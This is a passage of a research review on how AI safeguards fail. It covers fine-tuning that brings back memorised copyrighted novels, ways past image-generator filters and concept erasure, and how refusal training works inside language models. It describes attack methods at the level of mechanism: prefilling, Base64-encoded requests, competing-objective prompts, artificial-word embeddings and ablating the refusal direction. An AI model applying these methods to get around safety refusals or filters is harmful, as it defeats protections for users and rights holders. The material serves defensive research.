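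Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that some closed models contain much the same text as Llama. The safeguards made the text harder to extract, at least with Claude and GPT-4.1, but did not remove it.

### Fine-tuning brings withheld text back

If a safeguard only suppresses memorised text, further training might undo it. Two groups have tested this with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little more on a small set of examples.

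*Memorization* (Ma, Domingo and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The base version was trained only to continue text, while Meta trained the instruct version further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Both versions were given 500-token extracts from nine books on Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly public-domain works, and the next 30 tokens each generated were compared with the original. The base version did well on five books and reproduced *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* almost perfectly. The instruct version reproduced almost nothing from any of them.

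After fine-tuning on 500 or 1,000 passages from other books, the instruct version recovered much of the text of the same five books, with a similarity score of about 90% for *Alice*. Four other books showed no improvement. Two of them had joined Project Gutenberg after the model's training data ended, and two were obscure. If fine-tuning had only made the model better at guessing, these four should have improved as well. Fine-tuning also made little difference to the base version, which had no suppression to undo.

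Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found a similar effect in deployed models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to turn plot summaries into passages of fiction, a plausible task for a writing assistant. They then gave the models summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other authors.

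Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o followed the summaries but wrote its own prose, and its longest match with any of the 81 test books was 26 words. After fine-tuning, the longest matches exceeded 460 words. Liu and colleagues also measured how much of each book the models reproduced, counting a word as covered if it fell within a matching run of at least five words in any generated text. Average coverage was 7.4% for the original GPT-4o and 48.5% across the three models after fine-tuning on a different author's work.

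That second figure mostly reflects short matches, pooled from 100 texts generated from each summary. About 77% of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words. Runs of 20 words or more made up about 12% of the coverage, or roughly 6% of an average book. Some books were copied much more extensively. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

The most direct evidence that the text was stored before fine-tuning comes from Llama 3.1 405B, which Liu and colleagues could test at three stages. Coverage reached 92.0% in the base version and was between 10.5% and 24.5% in the instruct version. Fine-tuning the instruct version on Murakami raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The model also recovered text from two French novels, even though the fine-tuning data was entirely in English.

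It is less clear why fine-tuning has this effect. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, the models reproduced about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as they did after training on Murakami. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories produced almost no long matches. They concluded that fine-tuning works by showing the model text that it probably saw in its original training. This is plausible, but simple machine-written stories also differ from Woolf in style, and the comparison used only one test book. A better control would use new literary fiction that no model had seen.

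Input filters would probably not have stopped this copying either, because the prompts contained plot summaries and no request to copy a book. The models also reproduced passages from parts of the book that the summary did not cover. In one case, 23 different prompts produced the same excerpt from *Midnight's Children*. Someone who fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose could publish copied text without knowing it.

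Gemini's output filter continued to work after fine-tuning. For several books, it returned empty replies along with the book's title, and Liu and colleagues attribute some of Gemini's lower scores to it. A provider can keep a filter in place however the user has changed the model, which is an advantage over refusal training. But Gemini still reproduced 42% of *Sapiens*, one of the books the filter blocked, in runs of at least 50 words. With 100 attempts per summary, many can fail and the rest still add up to a large part of the book.

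Liu and colleagues argue that this filter implies Google keeps copies of the books for comparison, but Google may not need them. MemFree's Bloom filter recognises passages without containing any readable text, and Google might use an index of similar fingerprints linked to titles.

### What the developers and courts have said

In 2023, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its "models do not store copies of the information that they learn from". Google made a similar statement in response to questions about copyright. OpenAI explained that a model consists of numbers, but so does a digital recording, so this does not settle whether a model contains a copy. The developers' description is reasonable for most of the books that Cooper and colleagues tested, but it is hard to defend for a model that can generate an entire novel from its first few words.

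In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case brought by a German music rights society. As Ahmed and colleagues summarise the ruling, both the text that a model outputs and the memorised text in its weights can be infringing copies. The case involved simple prompts, without a jailbreak. That weakens the defence Stability AI used against Getty, that nobody would write the prompts at issue there except to produce an infringement. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in January 2026.

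The ruling also contrasts with a High Court decision in London the same month, which found that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store Getty's photographs. The two courts considered different models and evidence, so they could both be right about the facts. Liu and colleagues think the London court might have decided differently if it had seen evidence that the weights retained copies.

In the United States, the strength of the safeguards may affect whether training on copyrighted books counts as fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In two 2025 cases, against Anthropic and Meta, federal judges ruled that such training can be fair use. In neither case had the writers who sued shown that the model reproduced substantial parts of their books. The Copyright Office wrote in May 2025 that safeguards which prevent infringing outputs would help a developer's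 fair use defence. Liu and colleagues argue that it should count against the developer if users can easily get around the safeguards.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with plain requests to continue a book, and each reproduced most of *Harry Potter* for less than $10. Developers can argue that an attacker who jailbreaks or fine-tunes a model is responsible for the result, but that argument doesn't cover copying in response to plain requests. Ahmed and colleagues accept that adversarial use may matter legally, and that spending $120 to extract a novel is a poor way to pirate it.

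Ahmed and colleagues reported their findings to all four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface, though the researchers do not say that Anthropic withdrew it because of their findings. They describe no specific fix by any company. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, their procedure still worked on some of the systems.

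## Do image generators still produce what their filters block?

Image generators still produce much of what their developers try to block, especially when a prompt describes the subject without naming it. Pictures are harder to filter than text. A text filter like MemFree can look up a run of words in a record of the training data, but a character like Mario can appear in any pose, so an image filter has no fixed string to look up.

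Developers mostly rely on prompt filters, classifiers that check the finished image, and concept erasure, which changes the model's weights so it no longer draws a named subject, style or kind of content.

Prompt filters act before an image is generated, and image classifiers act afterward. In *GuardPaint*, Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026) propose repairing the image while the model is still generating it. They report fewer harmful images with little loss of quality, though they were testing their own method.

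### Prompt filters

A word list blocks only the words its makers thought to include. A classifier can generalise further, but it is usually a separate model from the generator. *Mind the Gap* (2026) attributes some failures to prompts that the two models interpret differently, so the filter passes the prompt and the generator still draws the prohibited subject.

*CuRSE-Bench* (2026) tested five image generators, including three generations of Stable Diffusion, with culture-specific prompts that lack the obvious cues a filter might catch. Each system had a prompt filter and a built-in image filter. On average, 96.3% of the prompts passed both.

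Culture explains only a small part of this result, because about 88% of the control prompts also passed both filters. A picture that passed also wasn't necessarily harmful. If the generator failed to draw the offensive part, the image filter correctly passed it.

### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

Stable Diffusion's first public release included an image safety filter that its developers had not documented. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from the code how the filter operated in version 1.4.

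The checker uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both pictures and text into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers. OpenAI trained CLIP to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. The checker computes the embedding $v$ of the finished picture and compares it with 17 stored embeddings $c_1, \dots, c_{17}$, each made from a word or phrase for something prohibited. It blacks out the picture if, for any of them,

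$$\frac{v \cdot c_i}{\|v\|\,\|c_i\|} > t_i$$

The left side is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each concept has its own threshold $t_i$. The checker also stores three "special care" concepts. If a picture is close to one of those, the checker lowers the thresholds for the other 17 concepts and so blocks more pictures.

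The developers published the filter's concepts only as numbers, not words. Rando and colleagues ran lists of likely words through CLIP and looked for matches. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 concerned sexual content or nudity, and none covered violence. The three special care concepts described children, but they only tighten the check for sexual content, so even violent pictures of children passed.

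The checker was also unreliable on the content it did cover. An embedding summarises the whole picture, so if a scene contains many other things, explicit content may not bring the embedding close enough to a stored concept for the checker to block it. With one prompt for such a scene, explicit pictures passed about half the time. The checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts to draw Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced him in the prompt with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman.

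The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words to spare users from explicit material. Hiding the words gave little protection against attackers, who could recover them in the same way, and it kept companies that built products on Stable Diffusion from seeing that the list omitted violence.

People who download the model run the checker on their own computers, as a separate step after the model makes a picture. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues note in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) that the checker is easy to disable because the code and weights are both public. It can still protect users who don't want to see explicit pictures, and a company hosting the model can enforce it on customers.

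Newer image checks can apply a written policy instead of a fixed list of concepts. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) is a benchmark for such checks. Its rules combine visible attributes, such as a recognisable copyrighted character, with exemptions. The policies differ between a stock-photo service, a parody tool and a fan-convention site, so the right decision about the same picture can depend on which policy applies. Everyone can see what a written policy leaves out, whereas Stable Diffusion's list is hidden.

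### Characters that the prompt doesn't name

Stable Diffusion's original checker had no concepts for copyrighted characters. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily image generators draw such characters and which safeguards help. The researchers chose 50 well-known characters, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu, and used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, to judge whether each one appeared. Its judgements were 82.5% accurate.

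Playground v2.5, the open model studied most closely, drew about 60% of the characters when prompts named them. It drew about 48% from 60-word descriptions that left out the name. Five well-chosen keywords worked almost as well as the description, and 20 worked better. The best keywords were those that often appeared with the character's name in the captions of LAION, the image collection behind Stable Diffusion. For Mario, two generic words were enough. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused prompts that named Mario or Batman but drew both from descriptions.

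A user can therefore get a copyrighted character by accident, and a filter that only looks for names would not block it. He and colleagues tested two other safeguards. One was prompt rewriting, which OpenAI used with DALL·E 3. A language model expands the user's request into a longer prompt meant to keep the general idea but avoid the protected character. The researchers imitated this with GPT-4 and the instructions they had extracted from DALL·E.

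The other safeguard was a negative prompt, which tells the generator what to avoid. It works through the way these generators, called diffusion models, draw. The model starts with random noise and removes it over many steps. At step $t$ it predicts the noise $\epsilon$ in the unfinished picture $x_t$ twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once without, and then exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t, t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon(x_t, t)]$$

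An $\alpha$ above 1 pushes the picture further towards the prompt. A negative prompt $n$ replaces both unprompted predictions $\epsilon(x_t, t)$ with $\epsilon(x_t, n, t)$, so each step also moves the picture away from $n$.

The table shows how many of the 50 characters Playground v2.5 drew, averaged over three runs. The original prompts gave the character's name.

| Negative prompt | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
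|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten associated keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Rewriting alone cut the number by about half. Rewriting often failed because the new prompt still described the character. The rewritten prompt for Mario omitted his name but kept the red shirt, blue overalls, bushy moustache and red cap. Rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained more of its five most closely associated keywords than those that did not, with an average of 0.67 compared with 0.39.

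Telling the model to avoid a "copyrighted character" made no difference. Negative prompts helped only when they named the character or its features, and they worked best on rewritten prompts. The images still matched the general request, so a user who wanted a plumber still got one. But someone has to know which character to name, and He and colleagues assumed the developer had some way of finding out. If a description leads to a character that neither the user nor the developer has thought of, the developer won't know what to put in the negative prompt.

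*Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) adds an instruction to be creative and avoid infringing copyright, and combines it with rewriting and negative prompts. It finds that reducing infringement can make the picture less relevant to the request.

### Newer image and video generators

Developers have since extended their filters, but unnamed characters still get through. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, March 2026) tested fourteen generators with 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. Eleven were commercial services, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4 and Nano Banana, and three were open models that the researchers ran themselves. The main authors work at Sony AI, part of a company that owns a lot of intellectual property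 of this kind.

All fourteen image generators produced recognisable protected material in response to more than 10% of the prompts, and most did so for 30–45%. The open models refused none of the prompts. Refusal rates among the commercial services ranged from about 1% for Stability AI's models to 50% for Amazon's Titan Image G2, with GPT Image 1 at 16% and Runway's Gen-4 Image at 31%.

On average, prompts that gave the name produced recognisable material about 50% of the time, and prompts that only described the subject did so 27–28% of the time. The three strictest services, two from Amazon and one from Runway, refused about 80% of the prompts that gave a name. They stopped nearly every named character and celebrity, and most of the named prompts they let through were for logos. Descriptions got through far more often. Even Titan Image G2 refused only 29% of 30-word descriptions and 42%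 of 60-word ones.

The same three services refused only 1–2% of the logo prompts. DALL·E 3 was the exception among commercial services, refusing 24% of logo prompts, a higher share than in any other category. Logos are the closest thing in this test to Getty's watermark, and many of the generators reproduced them more often than any other category. Google's Imagen models refused prompts for superheroes and villains fairly often but hardly any others.

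The refusal rates come from the services' own error codes and are fairly reliable, though the codes don't distinguish blocked prompts from blocked pictures. The rates of recognisable material are much less reliable because a vision-language model judged the pictures. On a separate set of labelled images, the model was right only 67.7% of the time, compared with 53.5% for answering "no" to every image. It tended to report protected material where there was none, so the rates are probably too high. Hoag and colleagues also stress that "recognisable" is not a legal finding of infringement.

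The test also cannot isolate the effect of the filters, because nobody ran the same generator with its filters on and off. The strictest services produced the smallest amount of protected material, but their models may also have learned less of it. The test did not include OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5.

There is less evidence on video. He and colleagues tested one video generator, VideoFusion, which is now old. It drew 28.3 of the 50 characters when the prompt named them. Combining prompt rewriting with negative prompts reduced this to 11.3, compared with fewer than five on each of four image models. Hoag and colleagues cite a cease-and-desist letter in which Disney accused ByteDance of using its characters without permission in Seedance 2.0, a more recent video generator. The letter is an allegation and includes no figure for how often the model produces them.

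### Erasing a concept from the weights

If a model could not draw a character, users could not get one by rewording the prompt or disabling the filters. Developers can try to remove this ability by retraining the model on filtered data, but that takes a lot of computation. Gandikota and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on data without explicit images, took 150,000 GPU-hours. On 4,703 test prompts, it still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4.

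Their alternative, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), fine-tunes the finished model for 1,000 small steps and needs no pictures, only the name of the concept to erase. ESD uses two copies of the model. One keeps the original weights, and the other has weights $\theta$ that change during training. At each step, the changing copy makes an unfinished picture $x_t$ of the concept $c$. The frozen copy predicts the noise in it twice, giving $\epsilon_c$ with the concept's name and $\epsilon_0$ without it, and ESD combines the two predictions into a target:

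$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_0 - \eta\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_0)$$

Training then reduces the squared difference between this target and the changing copy's own prediction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\text{target}}\|_2^2$$

The bracket is the direction in which the name moves the picture, and the minus sign reverses it. The number $\eta$ sets the strength. Suppose that one value in the noise prediction is 2 without a prompt and 5 with "Van Gogh". With $\eta = 1$, the target is $2 - 3 = -1$. After training, the name "Van Gogh" moves the picture away from Van Gogh's style by as much as it used to move it closer. (The numbers are invented.)

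ESD has two versions, which change different weights. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture. It erases a style mainly when the prompt names it and does little damage to other styles. ESD-u changes the remaining layers and has a wider effect, which suits erasing nudity, because a model may draw it even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Using ESD-u to erase Van Gogh's style also removed parts of that style from pictures in other artists' styles.

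Someone with access to an image generator's weights can restore an erased concept by fine-tuning the model on pictures of it, much as fine-tuning brought back memorised novels in language models. Gandikota and colleagues therefore went too far when they claimed that their erasure method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

### Recovering erased concepts

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can still draw an erased concept without any change to its weights. They tested seven erasure methods, including ESD and negative prompts. For each erased concept, they used a few example pictures to search for an artificial "word" that made the model draw the concept again. This word was an embedding that no ordinary prompt would contain.

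Researchers used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object, such as churches and parachutes, from an image generator, then had a classifier look for the objects in its pictures. The original model produced the requested object 77.9% of the time. After erasure with one of the methods, ESD, an ordinary prompt produced it 0.2% of the time and an artificial word 60.1%. Across all seven methods, using an artificial word instead of an ordinary prompt raised the average success rate from 9.9% to 57.9% for objects and from 8.2% to 67.1% for the faces of Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie.

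Pham and colleagues tested whether the search could teach a model something it had never learned, in which case these results would prove little. They trained two small models on handwritten digits and left one digit out of the second model's data. The search worked much worse for the missing digit. It also did worse on concepts that were probably absent from Stable Diffusion's training data. The artificial words also worked in the original model, which suggests that erasure had moved the concept to different inputs. Pham and colleagues therefore compare erasure to an input filter, even though erasure changes the model's weights.

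The paper's conclusion that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented" goes beyond its results. Against a method called Forget-Me-Not, the search recovered chain saws in only 0.2% of pictures, and churches and springer spaniels in none. That doesn't prove those concepts were gone, since a better search might have found them. The attack also requires access to the model's weights, which customers of a hosted service don't have.

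### Does erasure remove the concept?

Researchers responded with methods that try to anticipate the attack. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) presents RECE, which builds on UCE, an earlier method that edits the cross-attention weights by direct calculation. RECE erases a concept with UCE, computes an embedding that brings the concept back, erases that too, and repeats the process. Another method, STEREO, first searches for adversarial prompts and then fine-tunes the model against them.

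*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) compares these with older methods on ten objects and three art styles. It distinguishes avoidance, in which the model retains a concept but is guided away from it, from removal, in which the model becomes much less likely to draw the concept. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept under different tests. The last column gives the rate for other concepts, which should stay high.

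| Method | Ordinary prompt | Artificial word | Added noise | Half-started picture | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 30.7% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 13.0% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 11.0% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
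| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods appear to work when tested with ordinary prompts, but the artificial-word search reveals differences between them. UCE, ESD-x and RECE mostly break the link between the concept and its name, while the last three methods suppress the concept more broadly. Gradient ascent directly trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely. The task-vector method trains the model to draw more of the concept, then moves the weights in the opposite direction.

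Lu and colleagues used no adversarial prompt in the added-noise test. They added extra random noise to the picture after each step, ran the model several times and kept the picture closest to the concept. This raised ESD-x from 3.6% to 30.7%, which is hard to explain if ESD-x had removed the concept.

In the half-started test, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the erased model finished the picture. STEREO scored 21.2% in this test, but 3.2% when the original model ran five steps. This is weaker evidence that the concept survived, because the original model may already have outlined it by step ten. The test also isn't a realistic attack, since anyone who has the original model can use it directly.

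Stronger erasure did more damage to other concepts. The classifier recognised them in 75.0% of pictures after UCE but only 52.8% after STEREO. This damage would matter to a developer who wanted to erase hundreds of characters, though Lu and colleagues didn't test erasure on that scale. *CRCE* (2025) notes that ESD, a weaker method, targets the named concept without considering related ones. A user may therefore still be able to generate Mario by describing him instead of naming him.

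Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, argue that researchers should worry less about what remains in a model's weights. They would rather have a model that learned someone's private data but has a statistical guarantee against revealing it than a model that was never trained on the data but might still reveal it. Their argument has some force, since the image model CommonCanvas could draw Mickey Mouse without having been trained on Disney's own pictures.

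The proposed guarantees come from testing the system on a sample of cases and using the results to bound how often it fails on new cases of the same kind. They suit ordinary users, whose requests resemble the sample. Prompts that an attacker finds by searching for failures aren't covered, because they aren't chosen the way the sample was.

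## What does refusal training change inside a language model?

Refusal training mainly changes how a language model begins its reply to a harmful request. In the open models that researchers have examined, it has much less effect on the rest of the reply if the model starts with something other than a refusal. Training can also change later parts of the reply, which makes attacks harder, but independent testers have defeated one of the most prominent attempts to do this.

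### How a model learns to refuse

Before refusal training, a language model just continues text, and it often continues a harmful request by answering it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested this with 330 harmful instructions. The base version of Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. The chat version, which Meta had trained to refuse, gave almost no harmful answers.

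Developers usually start with example refusals. People write suitable replies to a set of requests, and the model learns to imitate them by reducing the loss

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is token number $t$ of the example reply, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before it. The loss falls as the model gives each token of the example a higher probability.

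Preference optimisation comes next and uses comparisons between replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model generates its own replies and receives higher rewards for those people would prefer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward and trains the model on pairs of replies, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. For a harmful request, the preferred reply is normally a refusal.

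Some newer models also learn to reason about a written policy before they answer. OpenAI describes such a method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). The model first learns from examples of reasoning through the policy, and reinforcement learning then rewards replies that are both safe and helpful. In principle, a model that can apply a rule should handle unfamiliar requests better than one that has only seen refusals.

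### Competing goals and unfamiliar prompts

An early explanation of why jailbreaks work came from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who identified two weaknesses in refusal training.

One explanation for why jailbreaks work is called competing objectives. Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. Some jailbreaks ask the model to begin its reply cheerfully, and others forbid the usual wording of a refusal. To refuse, the model would have to disobey an instruction that looks harmless. Once it has written a cheerful opening, a refusal is also an unlikely continuation, because people rarely follow such an opening with a refusal.

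The other weakness, mismatched generalisation, arises because a model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training. The model may understand a request written in a form that never appeared in its refusal training. For example, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could read Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text, and answered some encoded requests that they would have refused in plain English.

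Wei and colleagues tested attacks built on these two ideas with 32 prompts adapted from the developers' own safety tests and 317 prompts written by GPT-4. The attacks succeeded on all 32 and on more than 96% of the prompts overall. The researchers counted any relevant answer as a success without checking whether it was accurate. When they replaced the cheerful opening with a plain greeting, or reversed the rules about wording, the attacks stopped working, so the content of those instructions mattered, not just the odd format.

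Those models are now out of date, but the explanation is still in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) combines attack techniques that a model can resist individually, and reports that the results support mismatched generalisation. Wei and colleagues had argued that larger models would not solve either mismatched generalisation or competing goals. A larger model is still trained towards competing goals, and it may be able to follow more kinds of prompt that its safety training never covered.

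### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call shallow safety alignment. A harmful answer $h$ has a first token $h_1$ and a remainder $h_{>1}$, so its probability is

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make the whole answer very unlikely by reducing only the first factor. Suppose a model begins a harmful answer 90% of the time and, having begun, completes it 80% of the time. The full answer then appears in 72% of attempts. If training cuts the first figure to 0.1% and leaves the second alone, the full answer appears in only 0.08% of attempts. But anyone who can get the model past the first token still has an 80% chance of getting the rest. (These numbers are invented.)

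To find out whether real models work like this, Qi and colleagues compared refusal-trained models with their base versions, one token at a time. They gave both versions the same harmful request and the same harmful answer up to a certain point, and measured how much their predictions for token $k$ differed:

$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}$$

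The sum runs over every possible token $v$. This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two versions make identical predictions. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and the base model gives the harmful one a probability of 80%. The divergence is about 1.54 if refusal training reduces that probability to 1%, but only about 0.007 if it reduces it to 75%. In both Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, the divergence was far higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

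The opening of a reply also strongly affected the rest of it. When Qi and colleagues started the replies of the base Llama model, which had no refusal training, with a standard apology and refusal, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. They then started the refusal-trained version's replies with the beginning of a harmful answer, a technique known as prefilling. The model gave harmful replies to 42.1% of requests when they supplied five tokens and 51.5% when they supplied ten. The rate levelled off at about 57%, so refusal training probably had some effect on later tokens too.

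Anyone who runs an open model can prefill its replies, and in 2024 Anthropic's interface for Claude also allowed this. Other attacks get the model to produce a compliant opening itself. Some search for a string of characters that makes such an opening more likely. Others change the sampling settings and retry until a reply happens to start without a refusal.

Ordinary training does little to change how a model behaves after the opening of a response. People who write example refusals don't start with half a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalised for continuing one.

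### How little fine-tuning it takes

As expected of shallow changes, these are also easy to reverse. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the refusal-trained Llama model on 100 harmful examples, and after only six weight updates, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens of its responses.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals as well. After training on summaries of everyday conversations, the same model answered 23.4% of the harmful requests, though Gemma's rate barely changed, at 2.0%. A company that adapts a model for customer service could therefore weaken the model's refusals without meaning to, and should test them again afterwards.

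Qi and colleagues found that penalising changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning is a partial remedy. Training Llama on the harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers to only 4.6% with the penalty, compared with 88.9% under the standard procedure. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could impose the penalty on its customers. It would not stop people who have downloaded the weights, because they choose their own training method.

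### A direction for refusal

Other researchers have looked for refusal in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token as it passes through the model's layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for a set of harmful requests and for a set of harmless ones, then subtracted:

$$r = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}$$

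The result is a direction, meaning a particular pattern of change across the whole list. To remove it from an activation $a$, one subtracts the part of $a$ that points along it:

$$a' = a - (\hat{r} \cdot a)\,\hat{r}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. If an activation had only two numbers, $(3, 4)$, and $\hat{r}$ were $(1, 0)$, the result would be $(0, 4)$.

Arditi and colleagues tested the effect of removing and adding the refusal direction in the activations of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but they answered many of them when the direction was removed. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma-7B responded to a question about the health benefits of yoga by saying that the information could be dangerous.

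Anyone with the weights can remove this direction permanently by editing them. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks, this edit made Qwen-7B comply with 79.2% of requests. Llama-2-7B complied with 79.9% without its usual standing instructions, which include safety rules, but with only 22.6% when it had them. Evidently, something other than this direction could still keep Llama from complying.

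Jailbreak prompts seem to suppress the same direction. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) examined four types of attack on three models and found that successful prompts shifted the models' activations away from refusal. When they restored activation along this direction to its normal level for harmful requests, most of the attacks failed. This is stronger evidence than the shift alone, which could have been a side effect.

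### More than one direction

Later work found that more than one direction inside a model can control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of taking an average. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five directions at right angles to each other, and mixtures of these directions also controlled refusal.

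Removing one direction can weaken another in a later layer even when the two are at right angles, so right angles alone don't show that they are separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore applied a stricter test, in which removing one direction had to leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer, and several directions passed. In a small Gemma model, removing four or more of these directions together disabled refusal more effectively than removing the original averaged direction.

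*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and related replies, including refusals to help with crime and replies to questions too vague to answer. Each had its own direction in the model's activations, typically with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 to the others. Adding any of these directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for more information. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined about 30–50% of requests that were vague or beyond its abilities.

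Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that removing a single well-chosen direction was enough to disable refusal in four models. If any one of a model's several refusal directions could produce a refusal by itself, the others would have made up for the loss. The result is consistent with a model that needs several directions working together to refuse, rather than one in which each direction is a separate defence.

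### What each explanation predicts

These explanations predict different remedies.

| Explanation | Attacks should work when they | Resistance should improve with |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Make refusal conflict with instructions or fluent text | Training that puts safety above the other goals |
| Mismatched generalisation | Use forms that safety training missed | Broader safety training |
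| Shallow alignment | Get the model past a refusal at the start | Training on later parts of the reply |
| Refusal direction | Weaken the direction in the activations | Training to refuse without it |

These explanations sometimes apply to the same event. A request for a cheerful opening creates a conflict between goals, and if the model writes that opening, it has passed the tokens where refusal training had the most effect. Arditi and colleagues measured the refusal direction just after the user's request, before the model chooses its first token, so the direction may produce the refusal opening.

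*Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in a model's activations. A jailbreak could therefore suppress refusal while the activations still marked the request as harmful. On the simplest reading of mismatched generalisation, by contrast, the model doesn't recognise an unfamiliar request as harmful. If the model does recognise the harm, strengthening the link between recognising harm and refusing might be more useful than adding safety examples.

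The claim that alignment is shallow has a similar difficulty. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal signs of harm become clearer as a harmful reply gets longer. These signs appear mainly when the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn, and faintly in the tokens of the reply itself. Qi and colleagues' finding therefore holds for what the model writes, but the model can still represent the harm later in the reply without acting on it.

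Most of this evidence comes from open models of modest size, because researchers need the weights to examine activations. The details may not hold for the largest commercial models.

### Teaching a model to recover midway

If refusal training fails because it covers only the opening, the obvious remedy is to train on replies that start badly and then recover. Qi and colleagues took a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and trained the model to reduce

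$$-\log p(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

where $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time $k$ was zero, which is ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. They used 256 such examples, and mixed in harmless requests with the model's original answers to preserve its other behaviour.

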